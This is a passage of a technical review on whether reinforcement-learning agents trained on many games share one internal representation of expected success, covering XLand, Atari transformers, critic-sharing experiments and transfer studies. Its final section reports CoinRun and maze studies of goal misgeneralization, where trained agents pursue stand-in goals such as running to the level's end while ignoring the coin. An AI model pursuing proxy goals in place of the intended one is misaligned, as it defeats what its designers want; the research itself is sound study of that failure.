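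A goal has one or more options, and each option is a list of conditions that must hold at the same time. For example, a player may have to put a black pyramid either near a yellow sphere or on an orange floor. The player earns a reward of 1 at every time step in which it satisfies at least one option, and 0 otherwise. All episodes last 900 steps, or about two minutes.

This format gives value a similar meaning in every task. The discount factor is 0.99, so if a player satisfies its goal and is certain to keep satisfying it for the remaining T steps, the value is

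100 × (1 − 0.99ᵀ)

The highest possible discounted return is 95 with 300 steps left and 63 with 100 left. For the first two thirds of an episode, value therefore depends mainly on how soon and how reliably the player will satisfy its goal. A predicted return of 50 means a similar degree of success in any XLand game. The fixed episode length also removes the link between success and survival that complicates value in many Atari games.

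### A value estimate for every option

The agent receives its goal, a camera image, and some information about its own movement and any object it is holding. An image network and an LSTM, a network with a memory, process everything except the goal. A small predictor then estimates whether each condition in the goal currently holds. During training, the simulator supplies the correct answers.

A module called GOAT, for "goal attention", combines this information with the goal. It runs once on the full goal and once on each option, and each time it selects the parts of the LSTM's output that are relevant. For the full goal (i = 0) and each option (i = 1, 2, …), it produces a list of features ĥᵢ and a value estimate:

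v̂ᵢ = f(ĥᵢ)

Each option's estimate is the expected return if the agent pursued only that option for the rest of the episode. The function f is a small neural network with the same weights for every option and task. The critic also normalizes returns the same way for all tasks, unlike the PopArt critic, which has a separate head for each Atari game.

The module then takes a weighted average of the features, and the policy head chooses an action from the result:

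ĥ = α₀ĥ₀ + α₁ĥ₁ + α₂ĥ₂ + …

αᵢ = exp(v̂ᵢ/0.1) / Σⱼ exp(v̂ⱼ/0.1)

Suppose the estimates are 1.0 for the full goal, 1.2 for option 1 and 0.7 for option 2. The weights are then about 12%, 88% and 1%, so the agent acts almost as if option 1 were its whole goal.

In an episode that Stooke and colleagues describe, the agent could see a black pyramid and an orange floor. Its estimate for the full goal was closest to its estimate for putting the pyramid on the floor. About 2.5 seconds into the episode, a yellow sphere came into view, and the estimate for putting the pyramid near the sphere rose sharply. The agent took the pyramid to the sphere instead.

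This agent is therefore designed to use value estimates to choose between options, unlike an ordinary actor-critic agent. But the weights depend only on the differences between estimates within one task, so they would stay the same if every estimate rose by the same amount. This means the design doesn't make the agent respond to a general signal that things are going well or badly. When a goal has only one option, that option is identical to the full goal, and the averaging has no effect.

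In one comparison, replacing the module with a simpler network cut the agent's score near the bottom of its range of tasks by about 30%. The replacement also removed the separate processing of each option, so the drop doesn't measure how much the value estimates contributed.

### A map of the agent's internal states

To study what the agent's network represents, Stooke and colleagues used a Kohonen network, also called a self-organizing map. They recorded the agent's activations as it played tasks from the test set. They report 30,000 episodes in the main text but 3,000 in the appendix, with 60 moments taken from each, for 180,000 states. They made separate maps for the LSTM, for the network that encodes the goal, and for the GOAT module.

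Each map has 900 units arranged in a disc, and each unit corresponds to a point in the space of activations. Each training step finds the unit nearest to a recorded state and moves it slightly toward that state. Its neighbors on the disc also move, but less. After many repetitions, units close together on the disc represent similar states. The procedure uses no labels, so value can shape the map only if it accounts for a good part of the variation in the activations.

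The researchers then colored each unit according to the share of its states that had a given property, such as the agent holding an object. To score a map, they used the color of the nearest unit to guess whether each state had the property, and calculated the balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of true cases identified + share of false cases identified)

Stooke and colleagues counted a property as represented if the balanced accuracy was at least 80%. If an agent is in a rewarding state 10% of the time, always guessing that it isn't is right 90% of the time but has a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

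Being in a rewarding state met this standard, as did being early in an episode and holding an object, in the maps of both the LSTM and the GOAT module. No map showed whether the agent had correctly predicted every condition in its goal, including those for options it might not be pursuing. The researchers concluded that the agent attends mainly to the option it is following.

The number of options in the goal was clear in the map of the goal network but not in the GOAT map, so at least one detail of the game no longer stood out by the time the network computed its policy and value. A supervised probe might still recover that detail, since this kind of map can miss information that accounts for little of the variation.

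The researchers also looked for single units whose activity differed depending on whether a state had a given property. They found units with a balanced accuracy above 75% for high predicted value, for being in a rewarding state, for being early in the episode, and for needing to change more than one condition to earn a reward. They counted a predicted value as high if it exceeded 7.5 after normalization. This threshold is hard to interpret, because predictions 7.5 standard deviations above the average return would be extremely rare.

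In a test of tool use, the agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp. It threw objects around until a slab came to rest against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and climbed it. Its value estimate rose quickly once the slab was in position. Stooke and colleagues noticed that the pattern on the GOAT map at that point looked very similar to the one at the end of the pyramid-and-sphere episode, and they described the agent as "content" in both. This is the closest they came to identifying a common state of "going well", but they compared only two episodes and judged the similarity by eye.

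They also checked whether the value estimates were consistent with one another. A player with several options can do at least as well as it would by pursuing only the best of them. With the best possible play, therefore,

V*(full goal) ≥ the largest V*(option i)

For goals with more than one option, the agent's estimates satisfied this rule about 90% of the time. This is some evidence that estimates for different goals share a scale, since the comparison makes sense only if they do. But the training objective included a term that pulled the estimate for the full goal toward the estimate computed from the averaged features, so the consistency may come largely from this term rather than from playing many games.

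### One common signal or several?

These results suggest that the agent has a "going well" state common to many tasks. Training excluded the test games and worlds, so the agent couldn't have memorized them. A single unit distinguished high predicted values from lower ones across the whole test set, even though the map had formed without any information about value.

The design guarantees part of this result, because the same value network f takes the GOAT features as input in every task. The last hidden layer of f must have a single readout direction, as in any critic with one common output. The map is further evidence that value is prominent one layer earlier, where the design does not require a common linear code.

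A shared representation of expected success could form only in the last few layers, because the LSTM doesn't receive the goal, and the same view of a purple sphere may be worth a lot under one goal and nothing under another. When the researchers changed the goal partway through an episode, the agent scored almost as well as when they also reset its memory, which suggests that the memory isn't tied to a particular goal.

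The analysis also pooled all the tasks, which can make separate value codes look like one. With 900 units, high-value states from different tasks could occupy different regions of the map, and the coloring would still identify them all. Separate codes could also explain the result for single units, though less easily. In the earlier example, feature x encodes value in game A, feature y encodes it in game B, and each is inactive in the other game. Low-value states in both games lie near (0, 0), while high-value states lie near (1, 0) in game A and (0, 1) in game B. If a unit's activity reflects its distance from the current state, a unit at (0, 0) separates high from low values in both games, even though the games share no code.

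The representation of rewarding states doesn't show that training on reward alone would produce such a signal. Stooke and colleagues stress that the agent never receives its reward as input and has to infer it from what it sees. But they trained part of the network to predict whether the conditions in the goal hold, and the GOAT module receives those predictions. The module only has to check whether all the conditions of some option are true to determine whether the current state is rewarding, which makes the representation less surprising.

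Elapsed time is another possible explanation. The agent usually needs time to reach a rewarding state, so rewarding states should be more common late in an episode. The GOAT map also distinguished early states from late ones. Comparing states from the same point in their episodes would separate the effect of time from that of success.

XLand's tasks are also much more alike than Atari games are. They have the same physics, body, controls, objects and reward format. A representation of expected success that worked across XLand might therefore depend on features such as "the object I need is close", which have no counterpart in *Bowling*.

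A version of the held-out-game test would suit this agent well. Researchers could fit a value probe to the GOAT features in tasks where the goal is to hold an object, then apply it to tasks where the goal is to see an opponent. They could also shift the features along the probe's direction in games with a single option, where value has no built-in influence on the choice of features. Stooke and colleagues did not alter any activations, so their analysis provides no evidence that the "content" state affects what the agent does.

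### Returns as tokens in 41 Atari games

Some agents that play many games have no conventional critic. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022), Lee, Nachum and colleagues trained a single transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on recordings of 41 Atari games. The recordings came from deep Q-networks at every stage of training, so they included both poor and expert play. The transformer reads each moment of play as a sequence of tokens: 36 patches of the screen, followed by the return, the action and the reward. It learns to predict each of the last three from everything before it.

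The return token gives the total reward still to come in the recording, without discounting. Individual rewards are limited to −1, 0 or 1. Returns are whole numbers from −20 to 100, and every game uses the same 121 tokens for them. The same token can represent different levels of success in different games. A return of 20 is almost the maximum in *Pong* but could be poor in a game with frequent rewards.

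The network predicts the returns of players with very different levels of skill, not its own returns, so its predictions are also not values in the usual sense.

If the network simply imitated the recordings, it would reproduce poor play along with good play. To avoid this, Lee and colleagues have it choose a high but plausible return before each action. They adjust the predicted probabilities as follows:

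P(R given expert play) ∝ P(R) × exp(10 × (R + 20)/120)

Suppose the network assigns a 50% probability to a return of 20 and 5% to a return of 50. The adjustment multiplies the odds in favor of the higher return by exp(2.5), or about 12, which makes 50 slightly more likely than 20. If the network samples 50, it chooses an action that fits a recording in which the player went on to score 50.

The return token feeds directly into the choice of action. Lee and colleagues tested its importance by training a version without return tokens, which only imitated the recorded actions. The full version scored higher in 31 of the 41 games. Its average human-normalized score, excluding the highest and lowest quarters of the results, was 126%, compared with 101% for the recordings it learned from. This is good evidence that information about returns improves the agent's play. But the token acts as a target,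 so the experiment doesn't show that the agent responds to an estimate of how well it is actually doing.

The shared tokens guarantee a common output across games. Once the network has sampled a return of 50, later computations receive the same token whatever the game. But the network could still use different features in each game to predict that return, as could a critic with one output for all games.

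Lee and colleagues held out five more games, including *Pong* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, but they trained the network further on 1% of each game's data before testing it. The network learned these games better than the alternatives did, so something useful carried over from the first 41. They measured this only through game scores, so we can't tell whether it was a common representation of returns or other general skills. Because they released their trained models, other researchers could fit a probe to the middle layers on 40 of the training games and test it on the remaining one.

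### Generalist agents trained by imitation

Other generalist agents learn only to copy actions. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a network trained on 604 tasks, including Atari and Procgen games, image captioning and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. Gato scored at least half as well as the expert on more than 450 of the tasks. Most of its game data came from specialist agents trained by reinforcement learning, but Gato itself only imitated. Its training loss covered only text and actions, so no part of the network learned to predict returns.

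Reed and colleagues kept only episodes that achieved at least 80% of the expert's return, so Gato saw few failures in its game data and had less reason to represent how badly an episode was going. Lee and colleagues found that removing weaker play helped a network that only imitated, but made their own method worse. Their method learns about returns, so it can benefit from examples of low ones.

More recent agents imitate play in commercial games. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) used 40,000 hours of online videos from more than 1,000 games. The researchers chose videos that showed players' controller inputs on screen, so they could recover the actions. From a single frame, NitroGen generates the next 16 actions by gradually turning random noise into a plausible sequence. It is trained without rewards. The researchers discarded segments in which the player did too little,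 but they didn't filter for successful play.

Magne and colleagues tested transfer by pretraining the network without one game and then training it on that game. With 30 hours of data from the new game, the pretrained network completed up to 52% more tasks than one trained from scratch. As with the Atari transformer, this improvement shows that playing skill transfers, but it doesn't show that the network represents success.

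SIMA 2 is a less clear case. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) trains Gemini Flash-Lite, a model that handles text and images, on recorded play in several 3D games so that it learns to write out keyboard and mouse actions. This stage includes no value prediction. The agent can then practice in a new game while other Gemini models propose tasks and score its attempts. These scores can serve as rewards, but they come from outside the agent. Whether the agent learns its own value estimate depends on whether this later stage trains a critic.

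Luo and colleagues present NitroGen and SIMA 2 as policies whose trained weights carry over between commercial games. That makes them good candidates for studying shared representations, but training by imitation doesn't guarantee that a policy contains a value estimate. A probe would need real outcomes as labels because there would be no critic to supply them.

### Success signals without a critic

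A network trained by imitation may still represent success. People often play differently when they are in trouble, so an imitator may need to recognize trouble to predict their actions. In Procgen, even an actor that had never learned to predict value retained most of the information about value that was available on the screen.

*SAFE* studied robot policies trained by imitation learning. A two-dimensional plot of one policy's features showed failing attempts at ten different tasks in the same region, which the researchers called a "failure zone". The plot resembles the XLand map, but distances between features were less reliable for detecting failure on new tasks. One simple detector measured whether the policy's current features were closer to those from past failures or past successes. Its average ROC-AUC fell from 80% on familiar tasks to 67% on new ones, while the best trained network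 lost only about three points.

The gap was largest on a benchmark with only a few tasks. There, the distance measure fell from 88% on familiar tasks to 53% on new ones, barely better than chance, while the trained network fell only from about 90% to 85%. Two readouts can therefore perform equally well on the tasks used to fit them but very differently on a new one. The XLand analysis relied on distances between activations and didn't hold out any tasks when coloring the map, so its accuracy doesn't show how well the same units would identify success in a new task.

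*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the units in a layer are enough to predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly. The most predictive units overlapped more than expected by chance across two sets of mathematics problems and one set of science questions. Setting 1% of the units in one layer to zero cut accuracy on a mathematics test from 75% to 37% but had little effect on factual recall. The paper calls this causal evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen units may simply have unusually large activations. The overlap also doesn't establish a common readout direction, since the same units could contribute to value with different weights in each set of questions.

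## Training experiments that share or separate the critic

Researchers can also look for common structure in value without examining a network's internal features. They vary how much of the critic several environments share, then compare the agents' scores. If value has much the same structure in two environments, sharing should help because what the critic learns in one speeds up learning in the other. If the structures differ, updates from one environment should make the critic's predictions in the other less accurate and lower the scores. This evidence about internal features is indirect because it comes from scores.

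### Value mismatch

Liu and colleagues studied what goes wrong when one critic serves many versions of the same task. Write V_z(s) for the value of an input s in environment z under the current policy, and V̄(s) for the average that a critic learns if it can't tell the environments apart. The value mismatch is the difference between the two:

e_z(s) = V_z(s) − V̄(s)

An advantage is a return minus the critic's prediction, so the averaging critic shifts every advantage in environment z by e_z(s). Advantages are too high where values are above average and too low where they are below it.

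In their small example with a shared state, the easy and the hard environment come up equally often. The agent has two actions, which return 1 and 0.9 in the easy environment and 0.2 and 0 in the hard one. The first action is better in both, so the environments don't disagree about what to do. Once the agent has learned to prefer it and the shared critic's estimate has settled near 0.6, the advantages are:

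| Environment and action | Return | Advantage with a shared critic | Advantage with separate values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, better action | 1 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Easy, worse action | 0.9 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Hard, better action | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Hard, worse action | 0 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

With the shared critic, training reinforces the wrong action in the easy environment and discourages the right one in the hard environment.

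These errors cancel in the average policy update. In a simplified model where each episode is a single decision, Liu and colleagues prove that the agent eventually reaches the best policy with either critic. But an agent learns from one sample after another, and each update affects which actions it tries next. With separate values, every update after some point makes the best action more likely, whereas with the shared average, the agent never stops making updates that lower that action's probability, although these become smaller. Real training ends after a limited number of updates, so an agent that learns more slowly can end up worse.

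The proof assumes fixed rewards, exact values and the same best action in every environment. None of these assumptions holds exactly for learned critics and longer games, so the evidence for a practical effect comes from the experiments.

### Telling the critic which level it is in

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to give the critic, but not the actor, an arbitrary index for the current level. They tried two designs. One has a value head for each level, just as the PopArt critic has one for each game. The other, called FiLM, rescales and shifts the common features for each level before a single head reads them:

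V_z(s) = w · (h(s) ⊙ (1 + γ_z) + β_z) + b

The network computes the lists γ_z and β_z from a learned embedding of the level. Multiplying out the formula shows that FiLM, like separate heads, gives each level its own readout direction, w ⊙ (1 + γ_z), but FiLM's directions can vary less freely. On Procgen, each new level adds 257 free numbers with separate heads but only 16 with FiLM, so FiLM's directions must all come from a small common set.

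The Procgen experiment used a separate agent for each of the 16 games. Each agent trained for 25 million time steps on 200 fixed levels, half easy and half hard. The actor and critic shared a torso. Each design had 10 random seeds, and the final agents were tested on 600 unseen levels per game. Compared with an ordinary shared critic, FiLM raised the average normalized score on unseen levels by 21.2%, and separate heads raised it by 40.8%.

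The gains varied a lot from game to game. Separate heads more than doubled the score in *BossFight* and *CaveFlyer* and nearly doubled it in *Climber*, but the scores in *Heist* and *Plunder* fell slightly. In the median game, the gain was about 25%.

Both designs also helped less on the training levels, where the gains were 16.5% and 24.2%. This pattern fits Raileanu and Fergus's argument that value prediction pushes a shared torso to recognize individual levels. When the critic receives the level's index, the torso no longer has to identify the level for it, which could leave the actor with features that carry over better to new levels. Liu and colleagues didn't measure the level information in the torso, so this is only one possible explanation.

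Differences in the scale of returns are a less likely explanation. Adding PopArt's normalization to the separate heads reduced the gain on unseen levels from 40.8% to 33.3%.

### An offset is not enough in CartPole

A simpler experiment gives more direct evidence about the form of the value code. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. Liu and colleagues trained agents under two gravity settings, 10 and 50, without showing them which one applied. Agents whose critic had a separate head for each setting earned returns close to the maximum of 200, while agents with a shared critic scored lower and less consistently. When both settings had the same gravity, all the critics did about equally well. A two-headed critic that sent every sample to the same head performed like the shared critic, so the benefit didn't come from the extra parameters.

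They also tried a shared critic with one learned offset for each setting:

V_z(s) = w · h(s) + b + β_z

This recovered only part of the gain, which suggests that the difference in value between the two settings changes from state to state.

A shared value code can also have a different scale in each environment. The CartPole result is evidence against a code in which only the offset differs, but not against a common direction with two scales, because every critic with separate scales also had separate directions. Scale could plausibly matter here, because if stronger gravity makes a tilted pole harder to keep from falling, the same tilt lowers the value by a different amount in each setting.

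### Common features still help

In BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot crosses uneven ground. Liu and colleagues trained it on 100 terrains and tested it on 100 new ones. The average return on the new terrains was 90.7 with a shared critic, 155.6 with FiLM and 190.4 with separate heads. Making the shared critic about five times larger didn't close the gap.

They also gave each terrain a separate value network. These networks learned much more slowly than either FiLM or separate heads on a common torso, although the agents eventually came close to FiLM's average on new terrains. So the terrains had something in common that was worth learning together, but it need not have been value. All the terrains require the critic to track the robot's legs and the obstacles ahead, and a separate network has to learn this from a hundredth of the data.

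These environments are all levels, terrains or physical settings of a single task. No agent in the study learned two different games. The levels of a Procgen game have the same objects, controls and scoring rules, so they are much more alike than *Boxing* and *Bowling*. Value mismatch may also be weaker between games, since an Atari screen usually makes the game obvious.

A critic may not need a separate readout for every level either. *Sparse Attention Guided Dynamic Value Estimation for Single-Task Multi-Scene Reinforcement Learning*, which found clusters of values among CoinRun levels, proposed a critic that predicts several candidate values for each screen and averages them:

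V(s) = α₁μ₁(s) + α₂μ₂(s) + …

The critic weights its candidates based on what has happened in the episode so far, so it doesn't need a level index. Levels with similar prospects can use the same candidate. This critic improved scores across a range of Procgen games, usually with two to five candidates. However, the researchers chose the number of candidates based on scores, so that number doesn't show how many value codes an agent contains.

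### One large critic for many tasks

Nauman and colleagues used a much wider range of tasks, 283 in total, mostly in simulated robot control but also including 26 Atari games. They trained a separate agent for each group of tasks, such as playing the 26 Atari games or manipulating 85 objects with a robot hand.

Each agent has a large critic and learns a 32-number embedding for every task from the critic's prediction errors. In the robot tasks, the actor receives the embedding too. The Atari agent has no separate actor and chooses actions by their predicted returns, like the deep Q-network that played *Seaquest*.

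Nauman and colleagues compared embeddings with separate heads on nine tasks for a simulated humanoid, including walking, climbing stairs and navigating a maze. Embeddings performed better at every network size. Agents with separate heads outperformed agents trained on single tasks only when the network was large enough.

This dependence on size complicates the indirect argument, because sharing may hurt in a small network due to too little capacity rather than a lack of common structure. The benefit of sharing changed with network size even though the nine tasks, and whatever structure their values have in common, stayed the same. Larger networks also had fewer gradient conflicts, in which an update that helps one task would harm another. Nauman and colleagues attributed about 62% of their method's improvement to the larger, regularized critic, more than to the embeddings or the classification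 loss.

In another experiment, one agent learned 80 tasks with 12 different robot bodies. When the researchers plotted the two main dimensions of variation among its task embeddings, tasks with the same body tended to lie close together. The critic's errors had shaped these embeddings, so knowing the body apparently helped the critic predict returns. But the plot doesn't show whether the groups share a readout direction for value.

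### A close reading of the Atari scores

The Atari comparison used a benchmark that allows only about 100,000 steps of play per game. The average human-normalized score rose from 0.667 for agents trained on one game each to 0.849 for the agent trained on all 26. The individual scores are much more mixed:

| Game | Trained on this game alone | Trained on all 26 games |
|---|---|---|
| *Boxing* | −0.1 | 45.1 |
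| *Krull* | 5,278 | 6,765 |
| *Road Runner* | 11,887 | 18,021 |
| *Bank Heist* | 960 | 105 |
| *Kangaroo* | 3,644 | 1,184 |
| *Q\*bert* | 4,781 | 1,955 |

The agent trained on all the games outscored the single-game agents in only 11 of the 26. That count could be off by one, because the single-game score printed for *Ms. Pac-Man* is identical to the one for *Kung-Fu Master* and is probably a copying error. *Boxing* accounts for about 80% of the rise in the average human-normalized score, because a human scores 12.1 there and a gain of 45 points counts heavily. Across the other 25 games, the average rose from about 0.69 to 0.73.

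Sharing one network improved performance in some Atari games and severely reduced it in others. Nauman and colleagues similarly found that in robot control, training on several tasks together usually helped when the robots had the same body, but only sometimes when the bodies differed. They say their results don't yet explain when tasks help each other.

They also tested whether a trained network helped an agent learn new tasks, including 20 more Atari games. Agents that started with weights learned on one group of tasks generally learned a new task faster than agents that started with random weights. In a comparison on 15 robot tasks, starting with trained weights also worked better than giving a new network the recorded experience from the earlier training. But every layer could change during the new training, so faster learning doesn't show whether an old readout direction still worked.

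Nauman and colleagues came closer to the held-out-game test with the robot hand, where they froze the network and changed only the task embedding. After 300 steps of experience with new objects, choosing the best embedding from training gave a success rate above 90% on 29 of them. The frozen network evidently contained something general. But the tasks may have differed very little, since they all used the same hand and the same kind of reward, and most of the training embeddings worked for most of the new objects. The test also measured how often the hand succeeded, not how well the critic predicted success.

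### Earlier transfer studies in Atari

Before agents of this kind, researchers usually trained a network on one game and moved part of it to another. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) notes that earlier Atari transfer work covered at most about a dozen games, which tended to be similar. In that paper, a single network trained on recordings of 40 games exceeded human scores in 40% of them. Nauman and colleagues list this network among the designs with separate heads, so separate heads can work on a large and varied set of games.

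In an older study, *How Transferable are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, Tyo and Lipton ran 111 trials with *Berzerk*, *Krull* and *River Raid*. In some trials, they copied four of a network's five layers from one game to another, froze them, and trained only a new output layer. This comes close to testing a linear value readout, because the new agent could play well only if that layer predicted returns in the new game from the old features.

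Results depended mostly on the new game. In *Berzerk*, features from the other two games led to worse final scores than training from scratch. In *River Raid*, no set of frozen features led to a useful policy, not even the features from *River Raid* itself. A good readout from those features must have existed, because the original agent had one, but training failed to find it again. A failed transfer between two games could have the same cause, so it is weak evidence that their value codes differ.

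Sabatelli and Geurts (2021), in *On The Transferability of Deep-Q Networks*, found the same kind of failure on a larger scale. They moved networks between ten Atari games, replaced the output layer, and trained the whole network on the new game. Their measure compares the areas under the two learning curves:

r = (area with transfer − area from scratch) / area from scratch

A positive r means that the old network helped. For one of the two algorithms, r was positive in only 28 of 90 pairings, and for the other it was mostly close to zero. Transfer could also depend on the order of the games. A network trained on *Boxing* helped in *Fishing Derby* (r = 0.55), but one trained on *Fishing Derby* hurt in *Boxing* (r = −0.89). A common value direction would connect the two games equally in either order, so this asymmetry must reflect something else about the games or the training.

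To find out why transfer was so poor, Sabatelli and Geurts used Catch, a simple game in which a paddle has to catch a falling ball. They gave a trained network a new random output layer and retrained it on the same game. When they trained only that layer, the agent became nearly perfect almost immediately. When they trained the whole network, it did worse than one trained from scratch in most versions of the game. Their explanation is that the random output layer and the trained features failed to adjust to each other. The game and the way its value was encoded were the same in both cases, and the outcome depended on which layers they trained.

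Successful transfer can be as hard to interpret. In another version of Catch, the agent received a reward only after five catches in a row. A new network received too little reward to learn anything, whereas a network trained on ordinary Catch could already catch balls and went on to improve. Its advantage may have been that it could earn the reward at all.

Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, had better results with games that were more alike. They used 72 versions of *Space Invaders*, *Breakout* and *Freeway* that came with the original cartridges, with changes such as invisible aliens or heavier traffic. Agents trained on the basic game could often play its other versions to some extent without further training. In most cases, another 10 million steps of training made them better than agents trained from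 scratch for the same time. Each transfer was between versions of one game, like the levels in Procgen. Rusu and colleagues explain that even small variations can be difficult for a critic because a state's value depends on everything that may happen later, so a rule change that affects only a few states can alter the values of many others.

### Reconciling heads and embeddings

Liu et al. and Nauman et al. both got their best results by combining shared features with some information about the task, but they disagree about where that information should enter the network.

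| | Liu and colleagues | Nauman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Environments in the comparison | Levels or terrains of one task | Nine tasks for one humanoid body |
| Design with the higher scores | Separate heads, ahead of FiLM | Task embeddings, ahead of separate heads |
| Where the critic receives the task's identity | At the final linear layer | At the input, before several nonlinear layers |
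| Does the actor receive it too? | No | Yes |

The difference may come from the tasks. The levels of a Procgen game have the same goal, so one rule for acting can work in all of them, and an actor that knew the level could use that information to memorize. When Liu and colleagues gave the actor the index in BipedalWalker, returns collapsed on both the training terrains and the new ones. The humanoid's actor, by contrast, has to know the task because the same posture calls for different actions in different tasks, such as staying put in one and running in another.

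Separate critic heads require every task's value to be linear in the shared features, which is probably easier to achieve for 200 levels with one goal than for nine tasks with different goals. The designs Nauman and colleagues describe also give the policy separate heads, so part of the difference they measured may come from the actor. Nobody has compared the two methods on one agent that learns many different games.

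### Why scores don't reveal the code

Whether or not separating the critic raises the score, the score doesn't establish whether the environments share a value representation. Suppose that one feature x encodes value in two environments, with V₁ = 10x and V₂ = 2x, and that a shared critic can't distinguish them. If the environments are equally common, the critic learns 6x. At x = 1 it predicts 6, although the true values are 10 and 2. Separate heads would remove these errors and could raise the score considerably, even though both environments have the same value direction.

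Conversely, a critic with one output can learn x + y and predict perfectly in two games whose value codes are separate, as in the earlier worked example. If both games also need the same early layers to detect edges and moving objects, one agent trained on both may learn faster than two agents trained separately. Sharing would then improve the score even without a common value code.

The trained networks themselves would be better evidence than their scores. In Liu and colleagues' Procgen critic, all 200 heads began as identical copies, and each then learned only from its own level. Large angles between the trained heads would show that training had moved them away from a common direction, but small angles would be ambiguous, since the heads might have stayed close to where they started. Liu and colleagues report returns, advantages and value errors, but not these angles.

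Another option is to build a critic that uses one value direction for all levels, with a separate scale and offset for each. If this critic did as well as one with unconstrained heads, one direction would be enough at the last layer. The torso could still compute the value differently in different levels, as in the example with x + y, so researchers would also need to probe earlier layers. The 26-game Atari agent of Nauman and colleagues is convenient for this because its image encoder never receives the game's embedding. If a value probe fitted on the encoder's output in 25 games also worked in the remaining one, the agent's design couldn't explain the result.

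## When the policy and the critic disagree in CoinRun

Even if one value direction worked in every game, it might not represent the agent's goal. When researchers changed the scene in a CoinRun experiment, the critic's estimate tracked the wrong thing, and the policy pursued a different wrong thing.

### Moving the coin

In ordinary CoinRun levels, the agent starts on the left and the coin is always at the far right. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random but reachable place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran to the end of the level and collected the coin only when they happened to run into it.

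The researchers later called this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. During training, reaching the coin, reaching the end wall and moving right all led to the same reward, so the agent could learn to pursue either of the last two instead of the first.

Agents trained on other Procgen games learned different stand-ins for success. In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. In a game where only opening chests earned a reward, an agent trained with few keys and many chests went out of its way to collect every key, even when half of them were useless. An agent that plays many games could therefore learn a different stand-in for each.

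### What the critic's estimate followed

A policy that ignores the coin could still have a critic that predicts returns correctly. The 2022 version of the paper, retitled *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic's average output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether the coin was visible made no significant difference at any stage.

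The critic should be somewhat insensitive to the coin, because a coin is worth less to an agent that doesn't seek it. But the critic's estimate was highest when the agent had missed the coin and reached the end wall, where the true value is close to zero because the agent will usually earn nothing.

A probe fitted to actual returns in ordinary levels could make the same mistake, since the wall and the reward always appear together there. If the held-out game also gives its reward at the end of a level, a direction that encodes "near the end" could pass even the held-out-game test. To rule this out, researchers would need levels in each game where the reward appears away from its usual cues.

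The averages may hide reactions to the coin in particular scenes. In an accompanying post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) plotted the critic's estimate over one test episode. They thought it plausible, but not certain, that the estimate responded to the coin. It responded far more strongly to the approaching wall.

They also tested the published agent from the 2020 attribution study, in which coins usually raised the value estimate. That agent ignored the moved coin too. Someone who saw only its attribution maps might have concluded that it was trying to reach coins.

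### A wall the agent can walk through

To compare the policy with the critic, Koch and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In a typical episode, the critic's value estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training. An agent pursuing high value should have stayed there or returned after passing through, but the actual agent kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

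The researchers concluded that the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, while the policy had learned to move right. They added that a policy could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value function. By the same reasoning, a multi-game agent could represent value accurately and in the same form across all its games, yet still pursue something else.

### How the two can come apart

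The critic shapes the policy only through past training updates, so the agent can take actions that the critic rates poorly, as jbkjr and Langosco point out.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coin is worth 10 and the critic predicts 9 just before the wall and 6 just beyond it. If training continued, a step through the wall with no reward would have an estimated advantage of

0 + 0.999 × 6 − 9 ≈ −3

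The update would make moving right less likely at that point. It would also lower the critic's prediction there, so the disagreement might not last. During testing, there are no updates to correct the disagreement.

The actor and critic also need different information, as in the assembly-line example. The critic's target rises as the agent gets closer to the coin and has fewer dangers left to pass, so cues about progress, such as the end wall, help the critic predict it. The actor can do well by moving right and avoiding obstacles, without information about how far the agent has come. This difference plausibly explains the two stand-ins, though the experiment didn't test this. The actor and critic disagreed even though they shared a torso and so read the same features.

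*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) found a related gap in agents that receive a goal as input. A policy performed worse when its goal representation was trained to predict value than when the representation was trained together with the actor. The value estimates were reliable, so their quality didn't explain the difference.

### How far the CoinRun result reaches

The agent never encountered a permeable wall or the space beyond a level's end in training, so the policy and critic were both extrapolating, and the critic's lower estimates there may mean little. In ordinary levels, moving right also brings the agent closer to the wall. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the policy and critic disagree in the situations they were trained on.

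Walking through the wall is also weaker evidence than failing to return. An agent that chooses actions by their value has to predict where each action leads, and this agent had met only solid walls, so it had no reason to expect to pass through this one. Once on the other side, it could have turned back, but its network had no memory and saw one frame at a time, so it could respond to the wall only while it was on the screen.

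The 114 trials are also repeated encounters with a wall rather than separately trained agents. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that retraining a maze agent with a different random seed can change which goal it pursues in unfamiliar mazes. The specific pair of stand-ins in CoinRun could therefore be partly due to chance.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), a larger study, suggests a better way to compare policies with critics. Brown and Young trained 108 PPO agents to reach objects of particular colors and shapes, some with one goal and others with two goals in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. A model that gave each object a single score for each agent correctly predicted which object the agent reached first more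 often in about 90% of held-out pairs.

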